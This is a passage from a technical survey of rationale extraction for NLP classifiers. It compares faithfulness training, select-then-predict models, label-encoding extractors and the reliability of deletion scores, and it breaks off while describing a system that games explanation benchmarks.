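Atanasova and colleagues also trained for faithfulness, rewarding the model when its label stayed the same with only the selected sentences and changed without them. This combines the aims of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Accuracy changed by +0.2 points on FEVER, −0.1 on MultiRC and +1.7 on film reviews. The share of FEVER texts that kept their label with only the selected sentences rose from 85.1% to 97.4%, while the share that kept it without those sentences barely fell, from 85.1% to 83.6%. The training evidently improved sufficiency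 much more than comprehensiveness, which may be why it did so little harm to accuracy.

### How the two deletion losses combine

Chan and colleagues' UNIREX, from 2022, trains for both deletion criteria and for agreement with human rationales. It comes in two main versions. In the dual version, the classifier and the extractor are separate networks. In the shared version, one network reads the text, and two small output layers produce the label and the token scores. The full objective is

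L = CE(x) + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_plaus

The plausibility term, L_plaus, treats each token as a small classification problem: did people mark it or not? The other two are the margin losses. If both have weight a and neither has reached its margin, then, leaving out constants, the first three terms become

CE(x) + a · [CE(x) − CE(c)] + a · [CE(r) − CE(x)] = CE(x) + a · CE(r) − a · CE(c)

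When the classifier is trained for both criteria, the two extra CE(x) terms cancel, so the full text keeps a weight of 1 until one of the margins is reached. With a = 0.5, its weight would be 0.5 in training for sufficiency alone and 1.5 in training for comprehensiveness alone. With a = 1, training for sufficiency alone would remove the full text from the loss. The remaining terms push the loss on the rationale below the loss on the complement, much like the penalty in Yu and colleagues' adversarial system, except that here the classifier has to produce the difference. If the comprehensiveness margin is reached first, the weight of the full text falls to 1 − a.

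One way sufficiency training could hurt accuracy is by reducing the weight of full texts. Combining the losses offsets that reduction but keeps the term that rewards mistakes on the complement.

### Small costs and noisy measurements

Chan and colleagues used the shared version to compare the losses on SST, always including the plausibility term. Accuracy was 94.16% with sufficiency, 93.59% with comprehensiveness and 93.68% with both. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.39, 0.11 and 0.67 points, respectively. The order agrees with IvRA's, but the largest gap, 0.57 points, amounts to about ten of the 1,821 test sentences.

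Another pair of results shows how noisy these figures are. In the dual version, the plausibility term trains only the extractor, so when it is the only explanation term, the classifier learns from cross-entropy alone, just like an ordinary classifier. This classifier scored 94.86% on SST and the ordinary one 93.81%, a difference almost twice the gap between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Results from five datasets are more informative. The table gives accuracy for SST and for CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and F1 for the other three. FRESH and A2R are select-then-predict models. FRESH trains its classifier on rationales from a separate extractor, and A2R adds a second classifier that takes the full text as input during training.

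| System | SST | Film reviews | CoS-E | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.8 | 95.3 | 63.6 | 69.8 | 90.8 |
| UNIREX, dual | 93.8 | 94.3 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 90.5 |
| UNIREX, shared | 93.7 | 94.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| FRESH | 78.8 | 94.0 | 24.8 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| A2R | 79.4 | 79.8 | 21.8 | 36.4 | 52.7 |

UNIREX scored lower than the ordinary classifier in nine of these ten comparisons and tied in the other. On average, the dual version scored 0.9 points lower and the shared version 0.6 points lower. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, but their consistent direction suggests a small, real loss of accuracy.

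The select-then-predict models lost far more accuracy on most datasets. On CoS-E they did little better than guessing among five answers. On MultiRC, A2R had exactly the same F1 in all three runs, which suggests that it gave every question the same label. Its SUFF was a perfect 0.000 because its classifier uses only the rationale, so removing the rest of the input cannot change its output. The comparison may be unfair to these models, because Chan and colleagues averaged their results over rationales of five lengths, the shortest with only 1% of the tokens. If they did so for accuracy too, the averages include classifiers that received almost none of the text.

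These weak baselines also affect Chan and colleagues' headline result, that UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite score. The composite scales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. On SST, the worst accuracy was 78.78% and the best 94.86%, so when a version of UNIREX lost 0.84 points, its task score fell only from 0.935 to 0.882. If every method had been above 92%, the same loss would have lowered the score much more. The composite is useful for comparing overall balance within one group of methods, but it obscures how much accuracy each method loses.

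*REFER* (2023), a successor to *UNIREX*, trains the classifier and the extractor fully end to end, so that both can learn from the accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility objectives. It reports better results than earlier methods in most cases.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Chan and colleagues tested whether faithfulness carried over from SST to other datasets. It largely did, as the dual version's COMP was higher than its SUFF on every dataset, including hate speech, offensive language and irony, where all the classifiers performed poorly. The accuracy figures for other sentiment datasets are equally important. Yelp and Amazon are collections of customer reviews, and the numbers after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

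| Training on SST | SST | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 92.5 ± 2.1 | 91.1 ± 0.3 |
| Deletion losses, random rationales | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 86.3 ± 7.9 | 81.5 ± 7.0 |
| Deletion losses, gradient rationales | 93.0 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 13.2 | 77.9 ± 13.1 |
| UNIREX, dual | 93.8 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.5 | 89.4 ± 2.2 |
| UNIREX, shared | 93.7 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 1.6 | 81.8 ± 7.6 |

The shared version lost 0.1 points of accuracy on SST, but 5.9 on Yelp and 9.3 on Amazon. The classifiers trained with gradient rationales lost more on average, and their losses varied greatly between runs. The dual version lost much less. Testing only on data from the same source as the training data can therefore miss most of the accuracy loss.

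One possible cause is that comprehensiveness training teaches the classifier to discount redundant cues, which may be the only evidence in a customer review. This would not explain why the dual version, which used the same deletion losses, was much more stable. With three runs per system, the cause remains unclear.

### People predicting the classifier's answers

In Chan and colleagues' user study, five people read 50 SST sentences with highlighted rationales and guessed the model's label. They were right 83.6% of the time with the dual version of UNIREX, 72.0% with a version based on gradient rationales, and 41.2% with A2R trained with human rationales.

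A2R scored low because its rationales were plausible but misleading. They closely matched the human rationales, so people inferred the label the words suggested, but the model often predicted the opposite one. For example, it classified "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive. People were still about as confident with A2R's rationales as with the dual version's.

The study shows less about whether good rationales help, because people saw the rationale for the prediction they had to guess and could also judge the sentence for themselves. An accurate classifier was therefore easier to predict whatever its rationale. The study included a condition without rationales, but the right answer there was the sentence's correct label, not a model's prediction. People got 92.0% right in that condition and 81.2% when words marked by other people were highlighted, although the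 right answers were the same in both conditions. Agreement between participants was low, and Chan and colleagues present the study as a test of plausibility.

### What random rationales reveal

Chan and colleagues trained a classifier with random rationales, and it had a COMP of 0.171, compared with 0.119 for an ordinary classifier with integrated-gradient rationales. This was probably because the classifier had become more sensitive to deletions in general. Its accuracy on SST was no lower, so a classifier can adapt to an uninformative explanation without any visible loss of accuracy.

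The 0.119 baseline, however, was unusually weak. Integrated gradients approximates an integral by adding up gradients computed at several steps between an empty input and the real one. Chan and colleagues used only three steps, because more would have made training too slow. They also report what happens with more steps on the same unchanged classifier:

| Explanation | COMP (higher is better) | SUFF (lower is better) | Seconds per text |
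|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 3 steps | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary classifier, 50 steps | 0.265 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary classifier, 1,000 steps | 0.278 | 0.195 | 1.88 |
| Deletion losses, 3 steps | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.008 |
| UNIREX, dual | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.0009 |
| UNIREX, shared | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.0009 |

A more careful calculation raised COMP from 0.119 to 0.265 without retraining, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement. Training added another 0.03 to 0.05, which is within the variation between runs. The shared version's improvement in SUFF, from 0.199 to 0.113, is more convincing. UNIREX's clearest advantage is the speed of its extractor, which is about 100 times faster than 50-step integrated gradients.

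The random control changes both the classifier and the rationales, so the difference between 0.119 and 0.171 doesn't measure how much the classifier adapted. Measuring that would require applying the same random rationales to the ordinary classifier, whose COMP would probably be lower than 0.119.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare how much different criteria reduce accuracy, researchers would need to use the same network, extractor, rationale lengths and choice of label in every loss. They should tune each criterion equally and run each setting several times. They should pair the ordinary classifier with the best available post hoc explanation, and test random rationales both before and after training. At least one test set should come from a different source than the training data.

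Giving every loss the same weight would not be enough, because the same weight can exert very different pressure. It is more informative to vary the weight and report how accuracy changes as the explanations improve. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, did this for a loss that makes a classifier respond more strongly to human rationales than to random words from the same text. Their total loss is

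L = w · L_task + (1 − w) · L_rationale

For each combination of network and dataset, 30 models were trained using a range of values for w chosen by an optimization method. The models that no other model beats on both losses form a frontier, and each user can choose a model from it based on how much accuracy they are willing to give up.

A single result from the frontier can be misleading. On a hate-speech dataset, one model of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 0.8 points of accuracy while its agreement with human rationales rose by 1.1 points. Its sufficiency improved by 0.25 and its comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 9.35 points of accuracy on the same data, but cross-entropy had almost no influence on that model because its weight, w, was only 0.002. For six of the nine combinations of network and dataset, the selected model's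 accuracy was within 0.6 points of the original's, and in five of those six it was slightly higher.

Resck and colleagues picked these models by hand from plots of the test results, which makes the trade-offs look somewhat better than they would on new data. They also trained only the final layer of each language model on the combined loss, so the classifier could adapt less than in IvRA or UNIREX.

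## Classifiers that see only the rationale

A classifier that reads the whole text can use words outside its rationale, no matter how researchers weight its losses. Select-then-predict models prevent this by giving the classifier only the rationale. Most of these models derive from the one Lei and colleagues built in 2016.

### Learning which tokens to keep

The training texts come with ratings but no rationales, so the extractor has to learn what to select from the ratings alone. In Lei and colleagues' model, it computes a probability for every token, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask, a string of ones and zeros. The classifier reads only the tokens marked with a one. Training minimizes the average, over possible masks, of

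cost = prediction error + λ₁ · (tokens selected) + λ₂ · (switches)

where a switch is a change between selected and unselected from one token to the next. The λ₁ term favors short rationales and the λ₂ term favors unbroken phrases. In "A wonderful film, superbly acted", selecting "wonderful" and "superbly" takes two tokens and four switches, while selecting "superbly acted" takes two tokens and one switch. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, as in the beer experiments, the penalties are 10λ₁ and 4λ₁. The model prefers the phrase unless the separated words reduce the prediction error by more than 6λ₁.

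A text of six tokens has 64 possible masks, but a beer review of average length, 145 words, has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks and lower the probability of each in proportion to its loss. High-loss masks are lowered more, so low-loss masks become more likely over many samples. This method, called REINFORCE, gives noisy estimates because it uses a few masks to represent all of them.

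Lei and colleagues' model still selected sensible words. Of the words it selected to explain a beer's appearance rating, 96% were in sentences that people had labeled as describing appearance, compared with 80% for palate. The researchers had made the task easier by training on reviews whose ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. Otherwise, a remark about smell could have predicted the palate rating.

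### What withholding the text guarantees

The classifier never receives the words outside the rationale, so SUFF is exactly zero for any selection, however poor. Comprehensiveness has no such guarantee, because Lei and colleagues' loss function does not penalize evidence left in the unselected words. Yu and colleagues use an adversary that does penalize it.

The guarantee also applies only to the classifier, while the extractor reads the whole input. Changing an unselected word may lead the extractor to select different tokens, which may change the prediction. The unselected word then influenced the prediction, but the rationale doesn't show it. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their own select-then-predict model does not readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

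### An upper limit on accuracy

Let X be the text, Y its correct label and Z the rationale. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. If the extractor computes Z from X alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

The best classifier for full texts is at least as accurate as the best one for rationales, because a classifier that receives the full text could run the extractor itself and then apply the rationale's classifier to the result. Similarly, the lowest possible cross-entropy is no higher for full texts than for rationales. This minimum is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the input is known, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

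Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are positive and contain "wonderful", 10 are negative and contain "not wonderful", and 40 are negative and contain "dreadful". A classifier can label all of them correctly from the full text. If the extractor always selects just the adjective, the classifier can do no better than label "wonderful" positive, which is wrong for the 10 "not wonderful" reviews. Its accuracy is at most 90%, and its average cross-entropy is at least 0.27.

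An extractor that selects "not" in those ten reviews would bring the limit back to 100%. Selecting "film" in them would also do this, as long as the extractor never selects "film" in a positive review, because the classifier would learn to treat "film" as negative. The inequality limits how much information a rationale can carry about the label, but that information doesn't have to come from the meaning of the words.

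It also describes the best possible classifier, whereas a real one trained on limited data may do better with less text. Lei and colleagues tested this with questions from a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Their model searched for similar questions and scored 53.0 using the full body of each question, 54.6 using about 12% of the words, and 55.6 using about a third of them.

Human rationales can produce larger gains, as Carton and colleagues found on MultiRC. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained and tested BERT on human rationales, which raised F1 from 91.0 to 97.0 on film reviews and from 65.6 to 85.9 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about documents. These gains overstate what an extractor could achieve. People who know the label when they mark evidence can put information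 into Z that is not in X, so the inequality does not apply to their rationales. Many BoolQ documents were also too long for BERT, so the full-text model received only the passage whose words best matched the question.

### Accuracy at a fixed length

Jain and colleagues avoided sampling. Their method, FRESH, first trains a BERT classifier on full texts and uses its attention or gradients to score the tokens. A fixed rule then keeps either the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring unbroken span as the rationale, and a new BERT classifier trains on the rationales alone. The token scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because only the second one makes the predictions.

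The table compares FRESH, which here selects the tokens with the highest attention scores, with Lei and colleagues' method rebuilt on BERT. It gives the average F1 over five runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) |
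| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

FRESH lost one point on film reviews and nine on SST. Its rationales were much longer on film reviews, where 30% of an average review is about 220 tokens, than on SST, where 20% of a sentence is three or four. On MultiRC, FRESH reached 0.67 with gradient scores and unbroken spans, almost the full-text score. FRESH did worse in the UNIREX comparison, which included much shorter rationales.

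Paranjape and colleagues kept joint training but changed the length penalty. Their extractor selects whole sentences, and their loss is

cross-entropy on the rationale + β · Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

where pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j, π is the share of sentences the researchers want and β is a weight. It comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while preserving what it reveals about the label. If π is 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is 1.15 when pⱼ is 0.9, zero when pⱼ is 0.2 and 0.18 when pⱼ is 0.01. Selecting too little therefore has a cost too. The usual length penalty never rewards selecting more, even if it stops at a threshold. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, a thresholded penalty left only 4% of sentences on average, compared with 22% for the bottleneck. Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable and replaced it with a smooth approximation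 of the random draw, which lets ordinary gradients reach the extractor.

Their results, averaged over five runs, are below. For the last column, they also trained the extractor on human rationales for a quarter of the training texts.

| Dataset | Target share of sentences | F1, full text | F1, bottleneck | F1, with some human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
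| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 |

On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues also varied the target length of the rationales. Longer rationales made the classifier more accurate but agreed less with the short ones that people had marked.

### Missing information or failed training?

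A select-then-predict model can lose accuracy because its rationales are too short to hold the evidence, or because training did not find the best rationales of the allowed length. In the SST results above, Lei and colleagues' method averaged 16 points below the full-text classifier, but its best run was only six points below. All runs had the same length limit, so the limit explains at most about six points of the average loss.

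Human rationales recovered 4.1 of the 4.8 points lost on FEVER and 4.3 of the 4.7 lost on MultiRC. Short selections with enough evidence evidently existed in those two datasets, and training on labels alone had missed them. On film reviews, however, human rationales recovered only 1.4 of the seven points lost.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explained one way in which training fails. Suppose each text has two sentences, and the first is better evidence. If the extractor happens to start with the second, the classifier learns to read only second sentences. Their example has these losses:

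| | Classifier adapted to sentence 1 | Classifier adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

At the bottom right, the loss is 2. Changing only the extractor raises it to 10, and changing only the classifier raises it to 20. Both would have to change together to reach the lowest loss, 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking.

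Changing the extractor gradually doesn't help either. Let π₁ be the probability that the extractor selects sentence 1. For a fixed classifier, the expected loss is a straight line in π₁. If the classifier always adapts to the extractor, the loss is the minimum of these lines, which is concave, meaning that it bulges upward. With the two classifiers in the table, the loss rises from 2 at π₁ = 0 to 7.3 at π₁ = ⅔, then falls to 1 at π₁ = 1. Training that starts with π₁ below ⅔ therefore moves toward the worse sentence.

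Their remedy, A2R, adds a second classifier that reads the whole text, weighted by the extractor's scores, so it keeps learning from both sentences. The extractor trains on this classifier's loss and on a penalty for disagreement between the two classifiers' predictions. It receives no gradient from the classifier that reads only the rationale. A2R discards the second classifier after training, so the guarantee about unselected words still holds.

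To test this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a beer's aroma rating from one selected sentence, but first pretrained its classifier on only the opening sentences, which are usually about appearance. With ten rounds of this pretraining, Lei and colleagues' method reached 82.6% accuracy. With twenty, it reached 76.8% and selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews. The data and the length limit were the same, so the 5.8-point drop is due entirely to training. A2R reached 84.5% with ten rounds and 80.0% with twenty.

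Without the bad start, A2R was only slightly more accurate than Lei and colleagues' method, at 84.9% compared with 84.2% for aroma and 84.0% compared with 83.8% for palate. The rationales improved more than the accuracy did. Their agreement with people's choices, measured as F1, rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate.

### High accuracy from meaningless tokens

Another experiment by Yu, Zhang and colleagues shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their rationales. They put a comma or a period at the start of each review, chosen to match the aroma label 80% of the time. Lei and colleagues' method then selected the opening sentence in 99.9% of reviews. Its agreement with human rationales was 3.4, compared with 53.2 for A2R, but its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower (83.3% versus 85.8%).

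In that case the misleading clue was already in the data. An extractor can also create one, because it reads the whole text and can work out the label before it selects anything. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an example with images of handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?* An existing method trained an extractor to select one pixel per image, and the classifier identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. A single pixel contains almost no information about the digit's shape, but the extractor could signal the label through the pixel's position, using one position for every 3 and another for every 7.

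Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors masks that encode the label. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature. When the label is uncertain, the mask can encode a probability instead. A six-token review has 64 possible masks, which can encode 64 levels of confidence without using the meaning of any word.

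They also prove that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. The extractor can select just the more useful scan, since the classifier can infer the blood test's result from which scan it receives. The blood test is then missing from every explanation, even though it affects every prediction.

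Real text models show signs of this too. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a network to predict the decisions of select-then-predict models from the masks alone, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' method, the network was right 59.7% of the time on SST and 69.1% on IMDb, where guessing would give 50%. For FRESH, the figures were 52.2% and 54.2%. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove that the classifiers used the masks. Masks could also predict labels if, for example, critics tend to put praise and blame in different places. FRESH is less likely to develop a code, because its extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier. For jointly trained models, though, a high score from a few words is weak evidence that those words were informative.

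### Random words and an attacker

Liu and colleagues examined how a classifier comes to rely on meaningless tokens. They trained an extractor whose only objective was to keep about 10% of each beer review, so its choices were effectively random. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50%.

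The 58% probably understates how much sentiment the fragments contained, since the full-text classifier had never learned to read fragments. But the other classifier did poorly on new reviews, so most of its 95% must have come from coincidences in the training set. About fourteen words are often enough for a classifier to identify a particular review and memorize its label. The experiment shows how an extractor can begin to encode labels, although no deliberate encoding took place here because the words were selected at random. In joint training, a classifier that has learned to associate a period with positive reviews will reward the extractor for selecting periods in positive reviews, which strengthens the association.

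Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I, adds a second extractor, called an attacker, trained to select tokens that make the classifier give the wrong label. If the classifier treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a period from a negative review. The classifier learns to give every class equal probability on the attacker's selections, while it continues to learn the correct labels from the ordinary rationales. Training alternates between the attacker and the classifier.

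The attacker may also find real evidence, such as a compliment in a negative review. Suppose a phrase appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and that the extractor and the attacker select it wherever they can. The classifier does best to give "positive" a probability of

(P₁ + ½P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this probability is at least 0.75, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier will still label it correctly. But the formula also applies to the period. If every review contains a period, P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the classifier still labels the period positive with probability 0.75. The remedy must therefore work by raising the loss when the extractor uses the code. The cross-entropy on a positive review is 0.29 for the period but 0.05 for a phrase found in 90% of positive reviews and 10%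 of negative ones, so switching to the phrase lowers the extractor's loss.

In the experiments, the attacker often succeeded against ordinary models but only about half the time against those trained with A2I, which is no better than chance. A2I also improved Lei and colleagues' method on beer reviews, in tests with rationales of roughly 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.

| Aspect | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in agreement with human rationales (F1) |
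|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +0.9 to +3.1 | +4.1 to +9.0 |
| Aroma | +0.9 to +5.5 | +2.9 to +5.0 |
| Palate | 0.0 to +4.0 | +0.9 to +3.3 |

Agreement also rose in every test when Liu and colleagues added A2I to a newer method, FR, although accuracy sometimes fell by about a point. Each text result comes from a single run. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the beer reviews with human rationales are so one-sided. For appearance, 923 of 936 are positive. Liu and colleagues judge their models mainly by the rationales, arguing that a model can be accurate even when its rationales are trivial.

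Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 method from other researchers that changes the training objective, replacing cross-entropy with the norm, or length, of the vector in the network's final layer. Training on this norm does not directly reward the extractor for communicating the label. But a large norm shows only that the network responds strongly to the selected words, and it may not do so for a good reason.

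### Testing for an encoded label

Retraining a classifier on the rationales cannot reveal whether the extractor encodes the label in its choice of tokens, because the new classifier can learn the code too. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, instead trains an evaluator on texts with half their tokens removed at random. Because the removal doesn't depend on the label, the evaluator can learn only what the tokens themselves indicate. It then predicts labels from the extractor's rationales. If the original classifier is accurate on these rationales but the evaluator is not, the selection probably encodes the label.

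The evaluator could also fail on very short rationales. With half its tokens missing at random, a 145-word review keeps about 72 words and almost never fewer than 50, so a 14-word rationale is an unfamiliar input. A low score could then mean either that the rationale is a code or that the evaluator has not learned to handle so few words.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a conditional dependence. A rationale encodes the label if, given the same words, the label still depends on whether the extractor selected them. For example, nearly every review contains a period, so the presence of one doesn't help predict the label. But if the extractor selects the period only in positive reviews, a selected period reveals that the review is positive.

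This definition also covers some rationales that look sensible. In the example of 100 reviews, 60 contain "wonderful", and 50 of those (83%) are positive. If the extractor selects "wonderful" only when "not" is absent, all the reviews in which it selects the word are positive. The rationale "wonderful" then conveys the absence of "not", which a reader cannot see from the word alone. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by large language models.

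Human readers can also test rationales, though more crudely, because they don't know the code. Jain and colleagues showed people rationales from 100 film reviews, each an unbroken span, and asked for the sentiment. People were right 92% of the time with FRESH, 88% with Lei and colleagues' method, 84% with random spans and 99% with human rationales. Random spans scored high because almost any third of a long review reveals the verdict, so the test is weak for such reviews. On MultiRC, people scored 69% with FRESH, 57% with Lei and colleagues' method and 65% with random spans.

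### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg object that even a rationale made of meaningful words can mislead. They invent the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and would classify the same review as positive if it were about Hawaii. It could still select "disappointed", because that word reliably makes the classifier predict "negative". The rationale meets the usual standard of faithfulness because the classifier received only "disappointed", but the decision depended on "Iran".

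They argue that people understand a highlight either as a summary, made before any decision and containing everything the decision needs, or as evidence, chosen afterward to support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Its extractor may already have predicted a label, in which case the highlight is not a neutral summary. The highlight also isn't evidence for an earlier decision, since officially the classifier decides only after receiving it. Someone who disputes a decision on the grounds that it relied on an improper word cannot check the claim, because the word may have influenced the extractor without appearing in the rationale.

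Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the loss of accuracy, because people can usually explain a decision without making it worse. They calculate that FRESH's drop from 0.90 to 0.81 on SST amounts to 90% more errors.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The classifier first labels the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the label, and a final check tests whether the same classifier gives the same label from those words alone. The selection therefore cannot influence the decision or reduce its accuracy. But the check only establishes that the words are sufficient for the label. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" would pass if the classifier labeled that word alone as negative, even if "Iran" had determined the original decision. The classifier also has to make sensible predictions from fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg also trained it on randomly highlighted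 texts, which could change its accuracy on full texts.

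## Whether deletion scores still measure faithfulness

Every deletion score depends on how the classifier responds to fragments of reviews, and a classifier that is accurate on complete reviews can still be erratic on fragments. If the rationale for "A wonderful film, superbly acted" is "wonderful" and "superbly", COMP compares the classifier's output for the whole review with its output for "A film, acted". This fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that few of the reviews the classifier was trained on read like it.

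Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.98 to 0.55 on this fragment. Losing two favorable words may explain part of the drop, and the odd wording may explain the rest. If deleting only "A" and the comma lowered the probability to 0.80, a rationale made of those two tokens would have a COMP of 0.18, though neither token expresses an opinion about the film.

### What unfamiliar inputs add to a score

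That score isn't obviously wrong, since deleting the two tokens really did change the output. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that these causes can't be separated for a classifier that is already trained, because removing the words is what changed its output. In their view, asking what would have happened if such fragments had been familiar means asking about a classifier with different training.

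Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data, but the data do not determine how it responds to inputs that never occurred in them. That response therefore depends heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training texts and the settings the researchers chose. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, they call explanations based on such responses socially misaligned, because these explanations convey something other than what readers expect.

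One example is a BERT classifier that labels single words by sentiment. To measure a word's importance, researchers replace it with the mask token, a placeholder used in BERT's pretraining but not in its training for this task. Because each input is a single word, every masked input is the same, and a word's importance is the probability the classifier gives the label for that word minus the probability it gives for the mask. Suppose two training runs both give "wonderful" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The word's importance is 0.48 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about it.

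### Training on random fragments

The way researchers remove words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random from SNLI and SST texts and compared five removal methods. BERT and RoBERTa stayed most accurate when the mask token replaced the missing words or when the network could not attend to them. On SST, replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros made BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token. Averaging over words that a language model suggested for the gaps was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other methods used a majority vote over ten random deletions per text and this one used a single deletion. The choice of method may matter less for average scores on human rationales, since Kamp and colleagues found similar sufficiency whether they deleted the surrounding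 words or masked them.

Changing how the classifier was trained made a bigger difference than changing the removal method. For every text in a batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The full texts and the copies count equally. This is therefore the same mixture as in the sufficiency loss at a = 0.5 before the margin is reached, with random tokens as the rationale. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

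The table shows how this training affected BERT. The deletion scores come from a simple search that tries up to 1,000 random selections for each text and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | COMP (higher is better) | SUFF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 → 85.1 | 0.87 → 0.85 | −0.02 → 0.15 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 → 73.8 | 0.56 → 0.32 | −0.01 → −0.03 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 → 57.4 | 0.43 → 0.26 | −0.17 → −0.13 |
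| FEVER | 89.7 → 89.7 | 0.32 → 0.19 | −0.02 → −0.01 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 → 67.8 | 0.35 → 0.22 | −0.07 → −0.06 |
| SST | 92.9 → 92.4 | 0.56 → 0.49 | −0.01 → 0.03 |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. Each figure comes from the best of ten runs, and most of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons.

COMP fell on all six datasets. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar fragments make high scores easy to find, because some deletion will usually push the probability close to 0 or 1 if the classifier wasn't trained on fragments. COMP may also have fallen because training on random fragments rewards the correct label on texts like "A film, superbly acted", which is the opposite of what the comprehensiveness loss does. In that case, the lower COMP would accurately reflect the classifier's better use of redundant evidence.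 Under either explanation, the ordinary classifier's higher score is no reason to prefer it.

Random fragments still differ from those that an explanation method produces. Training on real rationales could take up to 1,000 times as much computation, and the rationales would change whenever the weights did. Hase and colleagues tried it on a small scale, for example by using real rationales only in the last pass through the data. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that this brief exposure left the classifiers less robust than training on random fragments did.

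### High scores from a fragment detector

A classifier that can recognize fragments can also be built to treat them differently from full texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

They took a finished classifier and an extractor, and trained a second BERT network to detect what kind of input it was reading. With two classes there are five kinds: a full text, the rationale for either label, and the complement for either label. The combined system then follows three rules:

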